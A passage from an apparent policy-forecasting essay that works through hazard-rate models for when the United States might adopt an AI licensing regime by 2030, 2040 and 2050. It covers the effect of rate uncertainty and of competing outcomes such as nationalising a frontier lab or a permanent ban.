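The probability of adoption rises from 36% by 2030 to 53% by 2040 and 65% by 2050. A constant hazard of 10.6% a year gives the same 36% by 2030, but 79% by 2040 and 93% by 2050. Two people who agree about the next four years could therefore still disagree widely about 2050. A disaster in the 2030s could push the later figures up sharply.

Uncertainty about the annual rate of adoption also lowers the long-range forecasts. Someone who thought rates of 3%, 8% and 15% equally likely would start with an average of 8.7%. If Congress had passed no licence by the end of 2040, the higher rates would look much less plausible, and the average should fall to about 5.6%. The chance of adoption by 2050, as estimated today, is about 79%, which is the average of the last column in the table. Treating 8.7% as known and permanent would give 89%.

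Other policies could also make a licence unnecessary, as the government's nuclear monopoly did until 1954. Manifold traders in February 2026 gave 41% to the United States or Britain nationalising a frontier lab by 2035, a number as soft as the site's others. Suppose that each year brings an 8% chance of a licence and a separate 4% chance of a public monopoly or a permanent ban that rules one out. The chance of a licence by 2050 falls from 86% to:

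(8 ÷ 12) × (1 − 0.88^24) ≈ 64%

The 2050 forecast is the chance that the country adopts a licence at some point by then, even if the licence is no longer in force in 2050. An AI licence could lapse, as the federal programme for chemical plants did.
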